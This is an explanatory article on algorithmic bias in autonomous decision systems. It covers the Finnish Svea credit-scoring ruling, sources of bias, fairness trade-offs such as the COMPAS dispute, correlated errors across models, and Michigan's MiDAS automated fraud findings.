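# Algorithmic bias in autonomous systems: how biased decisions arise when software acts without human review

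## What an autonomous decision is and where bias enters

Algorithmic bias is a systematic deviation of software's output from a statistical, moral or legal standard. It occurs both in software that only gives advice and in autonomous systems, which act on their own results. An autonomous system can cut off a benefit, reject an applicant or brake a car before anyone has examined the individual decision. Some of these systems use complex machine learning, while others are little more than a table of points. One such table determined the outcome of a Finnish man's credit application in July 2015.

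AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, living in a sparsely populated area, who applied to the finance company Svea Ekonomi for a loan to buy building materials online. Neither the company's own records nor the credit register showed any missed payments, and nobody asked about his income. The decision rested on a score. The scoring system used population data on how common bad credit records were in various groups, and it gave fewer points to men than to women and fewer to Finnish speakers than to Swedish speakers. Age and place of residence also affected the score. The man scored too low to get the loan, but he would have got it if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

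The parts of that refusal have standard names. A model is the rule, usually learned from past cases, that turns facts about a person (the inputs) into a prediction. The target is the quantity the model predicts, here a bad credit record. The score is the number the model produces for one person, and the threshold is the cut-off at which a score triggers an action. A proxy is a variable that carries information about another variable. For example, an address may be a proxy for income or race.

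Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, write the last steps as a formula. The model estimates *p*, the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender approves the loan if *p* is no higher than a threshold *t*. The threshold depends on what the lender could gain or lose. Suppose it earns 10 euros on a repaid loan and loses 90 on a default. Its expected profit is 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.1. A lender with higher margins would set *t* higher and accept applicants with the same scores as people the first lender rejected.

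One firm may produce the score and another set the threshold. In *Explaining Credit Scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer describe an Austrian woman whose phone company would not extend her contract at 10 euros a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked the agency for her score, it sent her an excellent one. Langenbucher and Bauer infer that the phone company had a fixed minimum score, so she faced two automated decisions, one that produced the score and one that applied the cut-off. Her court case dealt only with the score.

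In March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal banned Svea's practice and backed the ban with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, the tribunal accepted that lenders may assess creditworthiness, but said this means looking at the applicant's own credit history, income and assets, and that the decision may not rest solely on how other people have behaved. The country's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, in a statement carried by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, called the ruling the first legal decision on discrimination in automated credit granting and said that other lenders scored people in similar ways. The Finnish financial supervisor's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (FIN-FSA, 2026) found that some lenders had still not checked their scoring criteria against equality law.

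### When a decision counts as autonomous

A decision is autonomous if it takes effect on someone before any person has reviewed it. To review a decision here means to examine it individually, with the information, time and power to change it. The software can be simple or sophisticated. Roboticists often reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that adapt to unfamiliar surroundings, but this definition also covers Svea's points table, which did not adapt and still affected the applicant.

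Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify a person's role by whether the decision could have come out without them. If it could not, the person is a gate. If the process runs by default and the person can only stop or alter it, they are a switch. For timing, what matters is whether they can step in before the output takes effect, however long that takes. A reviewer can still properly review a batch of decisions held overnight, but an auditor who reads last week's logs can change only later decisions.

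There are four common arrangements, and in the first, software advises a person who makes the decision. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) describes a system that flags a traveller as suspicious and leaves the decision to an immigration officer, in contrast to an e-gate, which checks a passport and lets the traveller through by itself. When software advises, both the software and the officer can introduce bias. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, alleges that until 2018 the firm's underwriters could override its models on approvals and interest rates, and that some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes as a result. Earnest denies the allegations.

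Under the second arrangement, a person approves the output by rote. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may lack the time, context or skills to do more than "rubber stamp" what the computer has prepared. By Baum and Laux's causal test, the human is still in the loop, because a compulsory sign-off is a gate, however routine. But they also hold that effective oversight takes capacity, information and authority as well as the right causal position. If the test is instead whether a person reviews the decision, one approved by rote is autonomous in substance. British law leans the same way. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK privacy regulator, treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that the formal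 presence of a person may nonetheless be enough for an organisation to escape the legal safeguards. To judge whether a system is autonomous in practice, one would have to know how long the approvers spend on each case, what they can see and how often they change anything.

Software may also act first and leave the person affected to appeal. The British safeguards include information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a right to contest the result. These all come after the decision, sometimes long after. When the Finnish applicant asked Svea for its reasons, the company first replied that it owed him none. The Ombudsman then investigated for more than a year. The tribunal ruled two years and eight months after the refusal. Its ruling could still stop the practice, but it came too late to be much help to the applicant in buying his building materials.

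In the last arrangement, software acts and people have no practical way to appeal. Baum and Laux's example is a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct; people can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Slower decisions can also be impossible to appeal in practice when the person affected cannot find out what happened. Dun & Bradstreet withheld the workings of the Austrian woman's score as trade secrets. She needed a ruling from the EU's highest court, announced by the court in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), to establish that she was entitled to an explanation she could use to challenge the decision. At Earnest, according to the Attorney General, staff who declined an applicant had to pick the reasons from a menu that at times left out some of the educational variables in the model. An applicant whose college had lowered the score might then get a letter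 giving a different reason, and contest that instead.

One machine can combine several of these arrangements. The car in Baum and Laux's example brakes in an emergency without the driver's approval, picks a route that the driver may override, and changes lanes only after the driver confirms. So it makes more sense to apply the word "autonomous" to individual decisions than to whole products.

### Five sources of bias, and a sixth

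The best-known account of how bias enters such systems is *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017), by the Carnegie Mellon philosophers Danks and London. They distinguish five sources of bias, three in an algorithm's development and two in its use.

Training data bias arises when a model's training data deviate from the population, or from the moral norm, that the model is supposed to serve. Suppose a company plans to sell a self-driving car throughout the United States but gathers all its data in Pittsburgh. The car will learn Pittsburgh's driving customs, so its model may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh traffic but will be biased relative to traffic nationwide. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, add that even accurate data can mislead. If racism at a university holds back minority students, its records will show them succeeding less often, and a model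 trained on those records will predict that future minority students will also succeed less often. Measurement can also introduce bias. For example, a set of face images made from pictures of celebrities under-represents groups that have few celebrities. Universities and lenders also never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done, so their records lack those outcomes.

The second source, algorithmic focus, concerns which of the available information a model uses or ignores. Svea's use of gender is an example. According to FIN-FSA's (2020) summary of the ruling, the tribunal held that gender may never affect a credit decision. It found the use of native language particularly reprehensible but allowed that age might be acceptable, mainly for young applicants. Yet men in Finland defaulted more often than women, so gender was statistically informative. In cases like this, Danks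 and London see a forced choice between departing from the legal standard by using the variable and departing from the statistical standard by ignoring it.

Removing a forbidden variable such as race rarely eliminates bias, because other variables can act as proxies for it. Fazelpour and Danks explain that American zip codes correlate so strongly with race that a model without a race variable can reproduce racial patterns from addresses. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the average loan default rate of the applicant's college, which the Attorney General alleges penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Whether a proxy is objectionable depends on how it is used. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that a zip code is a sensible input for flood insurance, where it stands for terrain and past flooding, but a suspect one for university admission, where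 it probably stands for race or class.

Algorithmic processing bias comes from the calculation itself, typically because the designer has chosen a method that skews results in a known direction. This is often good practice. For example, a lender might have records of three borrowers from a village, one of whom defaulted. Three records are too few to conclude that the village's default rate is a third. A smoothed estimate pulls the figure towards the national average, which makes it biased for that village but much less sensitive to a single default. However, learning algorithms often favour whatever predicts well for the largest group, which makes their predictions worse for smaller groups.

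Transfer context bias appears when people use a system outside the setting its makers intended. Danks and London imagine a healthcare system that moves from a research hospital to a rural clinic. The clinic's patients differ from the hospital's, so the predictions will be less accurate, and if the software assumes the hospital's level of resources, it may also allocate care in morally flawed ways. The distinction between this and training data bias is slight and depends on what the makers intended. If a self-driving car trained on American roads is used in Britain, where people drive on the left, it shows transfer context bias if its makers meant it for America, but training data bias if they meant it for use worldwide.

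Interpretation bias, the fifth source, is a mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user takes it to contain. The user may be another piece of software. Danks and London describe a monitoring system that directs its surveillance according to each person's "surveillance value". That number could represent uncertainty about who the person is, the probability that they are currently doing something wrong, or their resemblance to past offenders in a database. If one module computes uncertainty about identity and the next treats it as the probability of wrongdoing, the system will direct more surveillance at people because they are hard to identify.

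These categories overlap, and Danks and London do not claim that the list is complete, but they help diagnose bias. In the Finnish case, the group default rates may have been perfectly accurate, so better data would not have answered the tribunal's main objections. The tribunal objected to the use of gender and language, which is a problem of focus, and to treating a fact about a group as an assessment of one man, which looks like a problem of interpretation.

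The choice of target can also introduce bias. It is not on the 2017 list, but Fazelpour and Danks put it first in their later account, under problem specification. Their example is a university that wants to predict "student success" and has to choose a way to measure it. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades will serve them worse in admissions than one that predicts second-year grades. A model can predict the wrong quantity even when the data are complete, the inputs are permissible, the calculation is sound and the setting is the intended one. Sargeant and Magnusson suggest detecting this problem by checking whether the gap between the measure and the real outcome differs between groups with the same legitimate characteristics.

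The choice of target comes before the other sources of bias, since it determines what the training data must record and which inputs look useful. It also contributes to interpretation bias. Staff who want to find students at risk of low grades will go wrong if they use a model built to predict who drops out, particularly if it is labeled only "student success". A clearer label would fix that misreading, but a badly chosen target requires a different model. Earnest's later model for new student loans may have had a bad target. The Attorney General alleges that the firm designed it, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model learns whom the underwriters used to approve rather than who repays.

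All six sources of bias can also affect software that only advises people. Danks and London single out autonomous systems because these need no human in the loop, active or passive, who could detect a bias and compensate for it. An underwriter who distrusts a college's default rate can give the score less weight when deciding. Svea's automated process did not collect the applicant's income, and it did not require anyone to review the decision before refusing a man with a clean payment record.

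## The difference between bias and error

An error is a decision that is wrong about a particular case. Svea's refusal of the Finnish applicant was an error if he would have repaid the loan, but nobody knows whether he would have, because Svea never lent him the money. The tribunal's objections to the scoring would have been just as strong if he would have defaulted and the refusal was correct. A single wrong decision is weak evidence of bias, and finding bias usually means examining the rule a system applies or its treatment of many people.

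### Random and systematic error

An error is random if it has no consistent direction and systematic if it does. Suppose a benefits agency estimates claimants' incomes from their bank statements. If its software sometimes misreads a digit, some estimates will be too high and others too low. If it counts transfers between a person's own accounts as earnings, it will overestimate the income of everyone who makes such transfers. Australia's welfare agency also made a systematic error when it spread a year's earnings evenly over its fortnights, because this credited people in irregular work with income in fortnights when they had none.

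A group disparity is a difference between groups in outcomes or error rates. Systematic error that falls mainly on one group will produce a disparity, but chance in a small sample or a real difference between the groups can also produce one.

Statisticians separate random from systematic error with a short piece of algebra. Let *v* be the true value and *e* the estimate. Imagine repeating the whole procedure many times with fresh data, and let *m* be the average of all the estimates. Each estimate misses by *e* − *v*, which equals (*m* − *v*) + (*e* − *m*). Squaring this gives (*m* − *v*)² + 2(*m* − *v*)(*e* − *m*) + (*e* − *m*)². Over many repetitions the middle term averages zero, because the estimates lie above *m* as much as below it. That leaves:

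mean squared error = (*m* − *v*)² + average of (*e* − *m*)² = bias² + variance

Variance is the part of the error that depends on which data were sampled. A lender may accept some bias to reduce variance, as with the smoothed default rate for a small village. Suppose the village's true default rate is 15%, the national rate is 10%, and the lender has records of three villagers. The share of defaulters among those three is an unbiased estimate, but it can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, and its variance is 0.15 × 0.85 / 3 = 0.0425. If the lender instead gives that share a weight of one quarter and the national rate three quarters, the estimate will average 11.25%. That is 3.75 points too low, so the squared bias is 0.0014. But the variance falls to 0.0027, so the mean squared error is 0.0041, less than a tenth of the unbiased estimate's.

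The method that achieves this accuracy also makes some borrowers look riskier than they are. In a village with a true default rate of 5%, its average estimate is 8.75%.

### Biased by which standard?

Danks and London point out that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In their figures for American professions, women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate statistically from the population. Whether either also deviates from a moral standard depends on the standard and on how the imbalance arose.

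Sometimes designers create a statistical bias on purpose to meet a moral standard. In one of Danks and London's examples, developers of a system that allocates healthcare train it on data that reflect the distribution they want, because a model of the existing, unjust distribution would help to preserve it. In another, an autonomous weapon has a module that stops it from firing at apparent enemy combatants near a protected historical site. Its designers intend the module to make the weapon's decisions deviate from those of a neutral algorithm.

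Standards can also conflict over the use of gender. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) notes that women usually pose a lower risk of later violence than men with similar criminal records. A score that ignores gender therefore overestimates women's risk, and some jurisdictions, such as Wisconsin, have adopted gender-specific tools to correct this. The same correction would count as bias under the Finnish tribunal's rule on gender if a lender made it. Calling a system biased therefore means little unless the standard is specified.

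### Equal errors, unequal treatment

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 100 frauds, and two systems, X and Y, look for them. Both systems catch 80 of the frauds in each group. They differ only in how they distribute their false accusations.

| | X, group 1 | X, group 2 | Y, group 1 | Y, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Honest people flagged | 90 | 90 | 45 | 135 |
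| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 47% | 64% | 37% |

Each system makes 180 false accusations and misses 40 frauds, so each correctly assesses 89% of people. Only Y treats the groups unequally. It is three times as likely to accuse an honest person in group 2 as an honest person in group 1.

Chance does not plausibly explain this gap. If Y flagged every honest person with the same 10% probability, the number flagged among 900 honest people would have an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 9. A count of 45 is five standard deviations below that average, whereas a split of 84 and 96 would be unremarkable. This check requires results for both groups. Someone whom Y wrongly flags may be able to prove the mistake, but cannot tell from their own case that Y makes such mistakes more often in their group.

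The check also needs a reliable record of who committed fraud. Suppose investigators have been lax with group 1 and harsh with group 2. Their files list only 50 of the 100 frauds in group 1. For group 2, the files list all 100, plus 50 honest people whose paperwork the investigators misread. A system that perfectly predicts the files will flag 50 people in group 1 and 150 in group 2. Measured against the files, it makes no errors, so its false positive rate is zero in both groups. In reality, it misses half the frauds in group 1 and wrongly flags 50 honest people in group 2.

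Real records can have this fault, which Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias. Police often arrest black and white Americans at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor ones such as drug use, so a model that accurately predicts arrests can overstate how often black people reoffend. Crime records also omit many offences. According to FBI figures cited in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people whose records show no new offence will therefore have committed one, and if the police catch one group more often than another, fairness tests that rely on those records may give misleading results.

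Even an accurate prediction may be a bad basis for a decision. Black Americans have less wealth and income on average than white Americans, partly because of past discrimination, and a bank's model may correctly predict more defaults among them. The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that a bank acting on such predictions compounds the earlier injustice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. She sees this as a moral reason not to act on them, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

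### Why several fairness standards cannot hold at once

A dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, made the conflict between fairness standards widely known. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be right, using an identity that holds for any system that flags people:

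FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who have the condition sought, such as fraud or reoffending.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the condition.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the condition whom the system misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags all the same.

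The identity follows from counting. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.2, 200 are frauds. A system with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 catches 160 of them. Since 80% of its flags are correct, it must flag 200 people in all, 40 of them honest. There are 800 honest people, so the false positive rate is 5%. If the base rate rises to 0.4 while the PPV and FNR stay the same, the system catches 320 of 400 frauds and flags 400 people, 80 of them honest. There are now only 600 honest people, so the false positive rate is 13.3%.

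Equalising the false positive rates would make something else unequal. To bring the second group's rate down to 5% while keeping its flags 80% reliable, the system would have to miss 70% of the frauds there instead of 20%. If it kept the miss rate at 20%, about 91% of its flags in the second group would be correct, compared with 80% in the first. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, found a similar trade-off. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping high-risk ratings equally reliable for both groups would have raised the miss rate for black defendants to around 70%.

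*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about three requirements for risk scores. The first is calibration, which means that among people with a score of, say, 30%, about 30% in each group have the condition being predicted. The second is that people who have the condition get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who lack it do too. Scores can meet all three requirements only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The same limit applies to approximate versions of the requirements, and it holds whether a person or a machine assigns the scores.

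A system can qualify for the exception for perfect prediction and still be biased. The system that reproduces the investigators' slanted files predicts them perfectly, so it would meet all three conditions if an auditor tested it against those files.

### Which standard matters

The theorems show that an algorithm usually can't meet every statistical standard of fairness, but not which standard to give up. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration is the only one of the proposed standards that fairness might require. In the paper's example, each person gets a coin labelled with its true probability of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land as often as their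 labels predict, each room will have 10 heads. An algorithm that reads the labels and predicts heads for anything above 0.5 will have a false positive rate of 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and miss rates of 10% and 40%. These rates differ even though the algorithm ignores which room a person is in and nobody could make better predictions.

System Y's gap could arise in the same way. Suppose the available data divide group 1 into 125 people with a 64% probability of fraud and 875 with about 2%, and group 2 into 215 people with a 37% probability and 785 with about 3%. An agency that flagged everyone above 30% would get exactly Y's results, even though its scores were accurate and its threshold was the same for everyone. Y's false accusations would fall mainly on group 2 because the agency's data are worse at separating honest people from fraudsters in that group. Hedden would not call the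 scores unfair for that alone, but accepts that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness.

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. But they warn that calibration does little to guarantee fair decisions. A bank could score applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore their incomes and credit histories. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores will be calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy black applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

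Other critics doubt that an example with rooms can settle what fairness means for groups with a history of oppression. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably reducing accuracy for others. They would ask why the agency's data on group 2 are so poor. Hu objects to calibration itself because everyone belongs to many groups, and a score cannot be calibrated for all of them unless it is perfectly accurate.

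The harm from unequal false positive rates also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives everyone rated high-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If System Y automatically fined everyone it flagged 1,000 euros, honest people in group 1 would lose 50 euros on average and those in group 2 would lose 150. If it offered them help instead, the same gap would be much less objectionable. For an autonomous system that imposes penalties, the false positive rate therefore deserves at least as much attention as calibration, because it is the share of innocent people whom the system punishes.

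### One model's mistakes, repeated

The number of errors matters, but so does whether they affect the same people each time. Suppose five caseworkers judge each claim independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid one. All five will reject the same valid claim only about once in 100,000 cases. If five offices run copies of a model that wrongly rejects 10% of valid claims, all five will reject the same 10%. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but the copied model concentrates them on the same people.

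A chance mistake becomes systematic when software repeats it in every decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank whose training data happen to include several borrowers called Jamila, all of whom defaulted. The model may learn that the name predicts default. With a different sample it would have learned something else, so before training the mistake counts as variance. Once the bank uses the trained model, every creditworthy Jamila faces the same mistake each time she applies. If other lenders use the model, or train their own on the same data, she may be unable to borrow anywhere. Similarly, a job applicant rejected by many employers that use the same vendor's software may have been assessed only once.

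Human mistakes vary only to the extent that people judge independently, so caseworkers who share a prejudice will share the errors it causes. Still, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a large American study in which employers were on average 2.1% less likely to call back black applicants than white ones, but differed greatly in how much they discriminated. An applicant who encountered a prejudiced employer could therefore hope for fairer treatment from the next one.

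Buying different models does not restore that variety, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas chance alone would produce a third. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also correlated, at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions.

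Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. Around 20% of applicants got no interview when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3% if the firms ranked people at random. Some of this difference is justified, since good judges should also agree that some applicants are unsuitable. But someone whom the models wrongly mark down is far less likely to find a firm that disagrees.

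Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics overstate the danger of firms sharing an algorithm. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm, and bias may be easier to find when all the results come from a single ranking. They give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms sharing an algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even if it is more accurate than what each would use alone, because independent judgements together draw on more information.

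The argument from a fixed number of jobs holds for hiring but not for fraud flags or blocked accounts, because no quota forces a system that wrongly accuses one person to spare another. Hedden and Raghavan grant that if every firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, a shared algorithm would leave more people without a job. Many autonomous systems use this kind of threshold.

### Choosing a remedy

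More data of the same kind will usually reduce variance, but it will not remove a bias that comes from the rule, the target or the way people recorded the outcomes. If the investigators' files are slanted, ten times as many files will only help a model reproduce the slant more exactly. Cutting System Y's false accusations by a third in each group would spare 60 innocent people, but the system would still wrongly flag 30 people in group 1 and 90 in group 2. Honest members of group 2 would still be three times as likely to face an accusation as those in group 1.

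Training that improves a model's selections can also introduce a new bias. Bone and colleagues tested ten language models on simulated hiring decisions before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text-predicting model into a usable assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience fitted the job. It also made them 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and the share of applicants rejected by every model rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. An employer who checked only how well the chosen applicants fitted their jobs would have seen only the improvement.

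The opposite mistake is to remove a disparity by adding errors. System Y would treat the groups equally if it wrongly flagged 135 honest people in each, but this would add 90 false accusations. If Y's gap comes from poor data on group 2, a better remedy is to collect more informative data about that group. If it comes from a slanted record, the agency needs a different target. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention that some developers predict arrests for violent crime rather than for any crime because they believe policing distorts those figures less. An agency that knows the direction and size of a slant can also correct for it in the calculation. Danks and London describe this as using one bias to offset another. If the gap comes from a real difference in base rates, only perfect prediction will satisfy every standard. Without it, the agency has to decide which kind of inequality to accept, or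 change what happens to the people it flags, for example by having someone check each case before stopping a payment.

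## Benefit fraud findings in Michigan and welfare debts in Australia

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, often without anyone checking the accusation first. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), compared benefit claims with wage records, sent questionnaires, issued findings of fraud and began collecting the money. Australia's government pursued welfare recipients in a similar way from 2015 to 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt. Both schemes used fixed rules and simple arithmetic instead of machine learning, and both treated income as if people had earned it evenly over time.

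### From flag to collection

To find fraud under Michigan law, the agency had to establish that it had overpaid a claimant and that the overpayment resulted from an intentional misrepresentation or omission. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling in a lawsuit by five former claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS did this.

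A case usually began when MiDAS checked employers' quarterly wage reports and flagged people who had received both wages and benefits in the same quarter. This was weak evidence of fraud, since people lose and find jobs in the middle of a quarter. The agency asked employers to break the wages down by week, but if an employer didn't, MiDAS spread the total evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Judge Alice Batchelder gave an example in a partial dissent from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). A woman receives benefits in January, then finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS would treat her as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks in January when she had no work. A case could also begin when a former employer objected, for example by saying that the claimant had quit.

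MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, which according to Batchelder did not contain the word "fraud". The first question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. The second was why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. Only the second question affected the result.

| Claimant's response | Result |
|---|---|
| Needed the money (1); someone else reported for me (6); someone else filed my claim (7); no reply | Fraud |
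| Had not yet been paid when reporting (2); gave net pay instead of gross (3); did not understand how to report (4); thought the employer reported it (5) | Overpayment by mistake, to be repaid |
| Other (8) | Case leaves the automatic process |

A claimant who thought they had qualified for the benefits could only answer "Other". Someone who denied giving false information but ticked "I needed the money" would still receive a finding of fraud.

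Claimants had 10 days to answer the questionnaire online or 14 by post. Those who had opted out of paper got an email that told them to check their account but gave no indication of an accusation. MiDAS also searched six years of past claims, so many of the people it contacted had long since stopped claiming, and it kept sending letters to addresses that had returned the agency's earlier mail. One plaintiff, Michelle Davison, testified that she had probably moved by the time the agency posted her questionnaire. She later gave the agency the address of a homeless shelter. It did not resend the questionnaire, but less than three weeks later it sent her a finding of fraud. Other claimants had a better chance to respond. Someone opened Patti Jo Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted to regularly deleting the agency's emails.

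The U.S. Department of Labor examined Michigan's MiDAS system in 2015 and found that most of the automated fraud findings it reviewed rested on an unreturned questionnaire. Failing to reply is poor evidence of fraud, but MiDAS had no better way to establish intent.

After a finding of fraud, MiDAS issued three notices that did not refer to one another. One explained the overpayment, another alleged intent without giving reasons, and the third demanded the money. Collection began unless the claimant appealed within 30 days. The agency sought the overpayment, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest of 1% a month. Cahoo's bill was $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. If a claimant did not pay, MiDAS sent orders to intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

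### Why the agency automated, and what its staff still did

A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended automation partly to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in another ruling in the same case that week that CSG had also suggested averaging wages when the employer did not respond and the claimant had no credible information. CSG advised the agency to make clear on the form that the inquiry concerned fraud, and to have an examiner review each decision the system recommended. An examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval. The agency adopted the averaging, but it gave claimants less information on its new form than on the old one and let the software issue findings by itself.

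Some cases involved staff, who could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire. The system recorded either an employee's name or "batch" beside each step. However, staff applied the same decision rules as the software, so an employee who recorded that a claimant had not replied would reach the same finding. Sometimes staff did less than the agency later suggested. An employee typed in answers that another plaintiff, Hyon Pak, had written by hand in 2012, and about four hours later his cases went from pending to closed in a step recorded as "batch". An employee nonetheless swore that she had decided them. The agency's witness attributed a third plaintiff's file to an examiner, but the file shows successive changes recorded as "batch" within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

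This makes it hard to count the autonomous decisions. The agency once estimated that about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been fully automatic. Its parent body later reported that the computer had resolved 40,195 of 62,784 cases, or 64%. The two figures must be based on different definitions. Even the higher figure may be too low if approval by rote does not count as review, because it leaves out cases in which staff merely followed the rules.

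### What the error rates measure

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it in December. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the figure comes from a review by the agency and the U.S. Department of Labor, which examined 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of those examined. Court papers later credited the figure to the state's Auditor General, and Batchelder noted in 2023 that it had come into question.

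The final review covered more cases. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made by itself and 44% of the 22,589 findings in cases that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). In total, they reversed about 44,000 findings.

All these percentages are shares of accusations that were found to be wrong. They are not false positive rates, which also depend on how many honest claimants the system did not accuse. An error rate of 93% means a positive predictive value of 7%, so a MiDAS fraud finding was very weak evidence that someone had committed fraud.

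The review was not a controlled comparison, so its results don't establish that investigators cut the error rate in half. Nobody assigned cases to the computer or to investigators at random, and the cases referred to investigators may have had stronger evidence to begin with. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, whether or not the claimant had committed fraud. Suppose that each group has 100 people, 70 of whom committed fraud, and that 80 findings in the first group and 30 in the second rest on unanswered questionnaires. The reviewers would reverse at least 80% of the first group's findings. They might reverse only 30% of the second's, if the 30 innocent people there were the ones who did not reply, even though the same number of people committed fraud in both groups.

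A reversal does not prove that the claimant was owed the money. The Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Other reversals reflected a lack of evidence. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency on cases with some staff involvement, put the reversal rate at 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a quarter. Federal officials had since disallowed this practice, so reviewers dropped such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often difficult to obtain.

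The same figures show that involving staff did not prevent the averaging mistake. Investigators who treat averaged wages as actual earnings will repeat the computer's error, however carefully they read the rest of the file. Reversal rates were also high outside MiDAS. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of all cases they heard, though people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

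The number of people affected also varies with what is being counted:

- About 20,000 is the number of residents whom MiDAS falsely accused without human involvement, according to Government Technology, which was writing before the review had finished.
- About 40,000 is the usual estimate of everyone wrongly accused, as in an explainer by University of Michigan STPP (2024), a public policy programme. It is easily confused with the 40,195 cases that the computer resolved alone, some of them correctly.
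- About 50,000 is the number of people accused, rightly or wrongly. The exact figure in the final review is 49,910.

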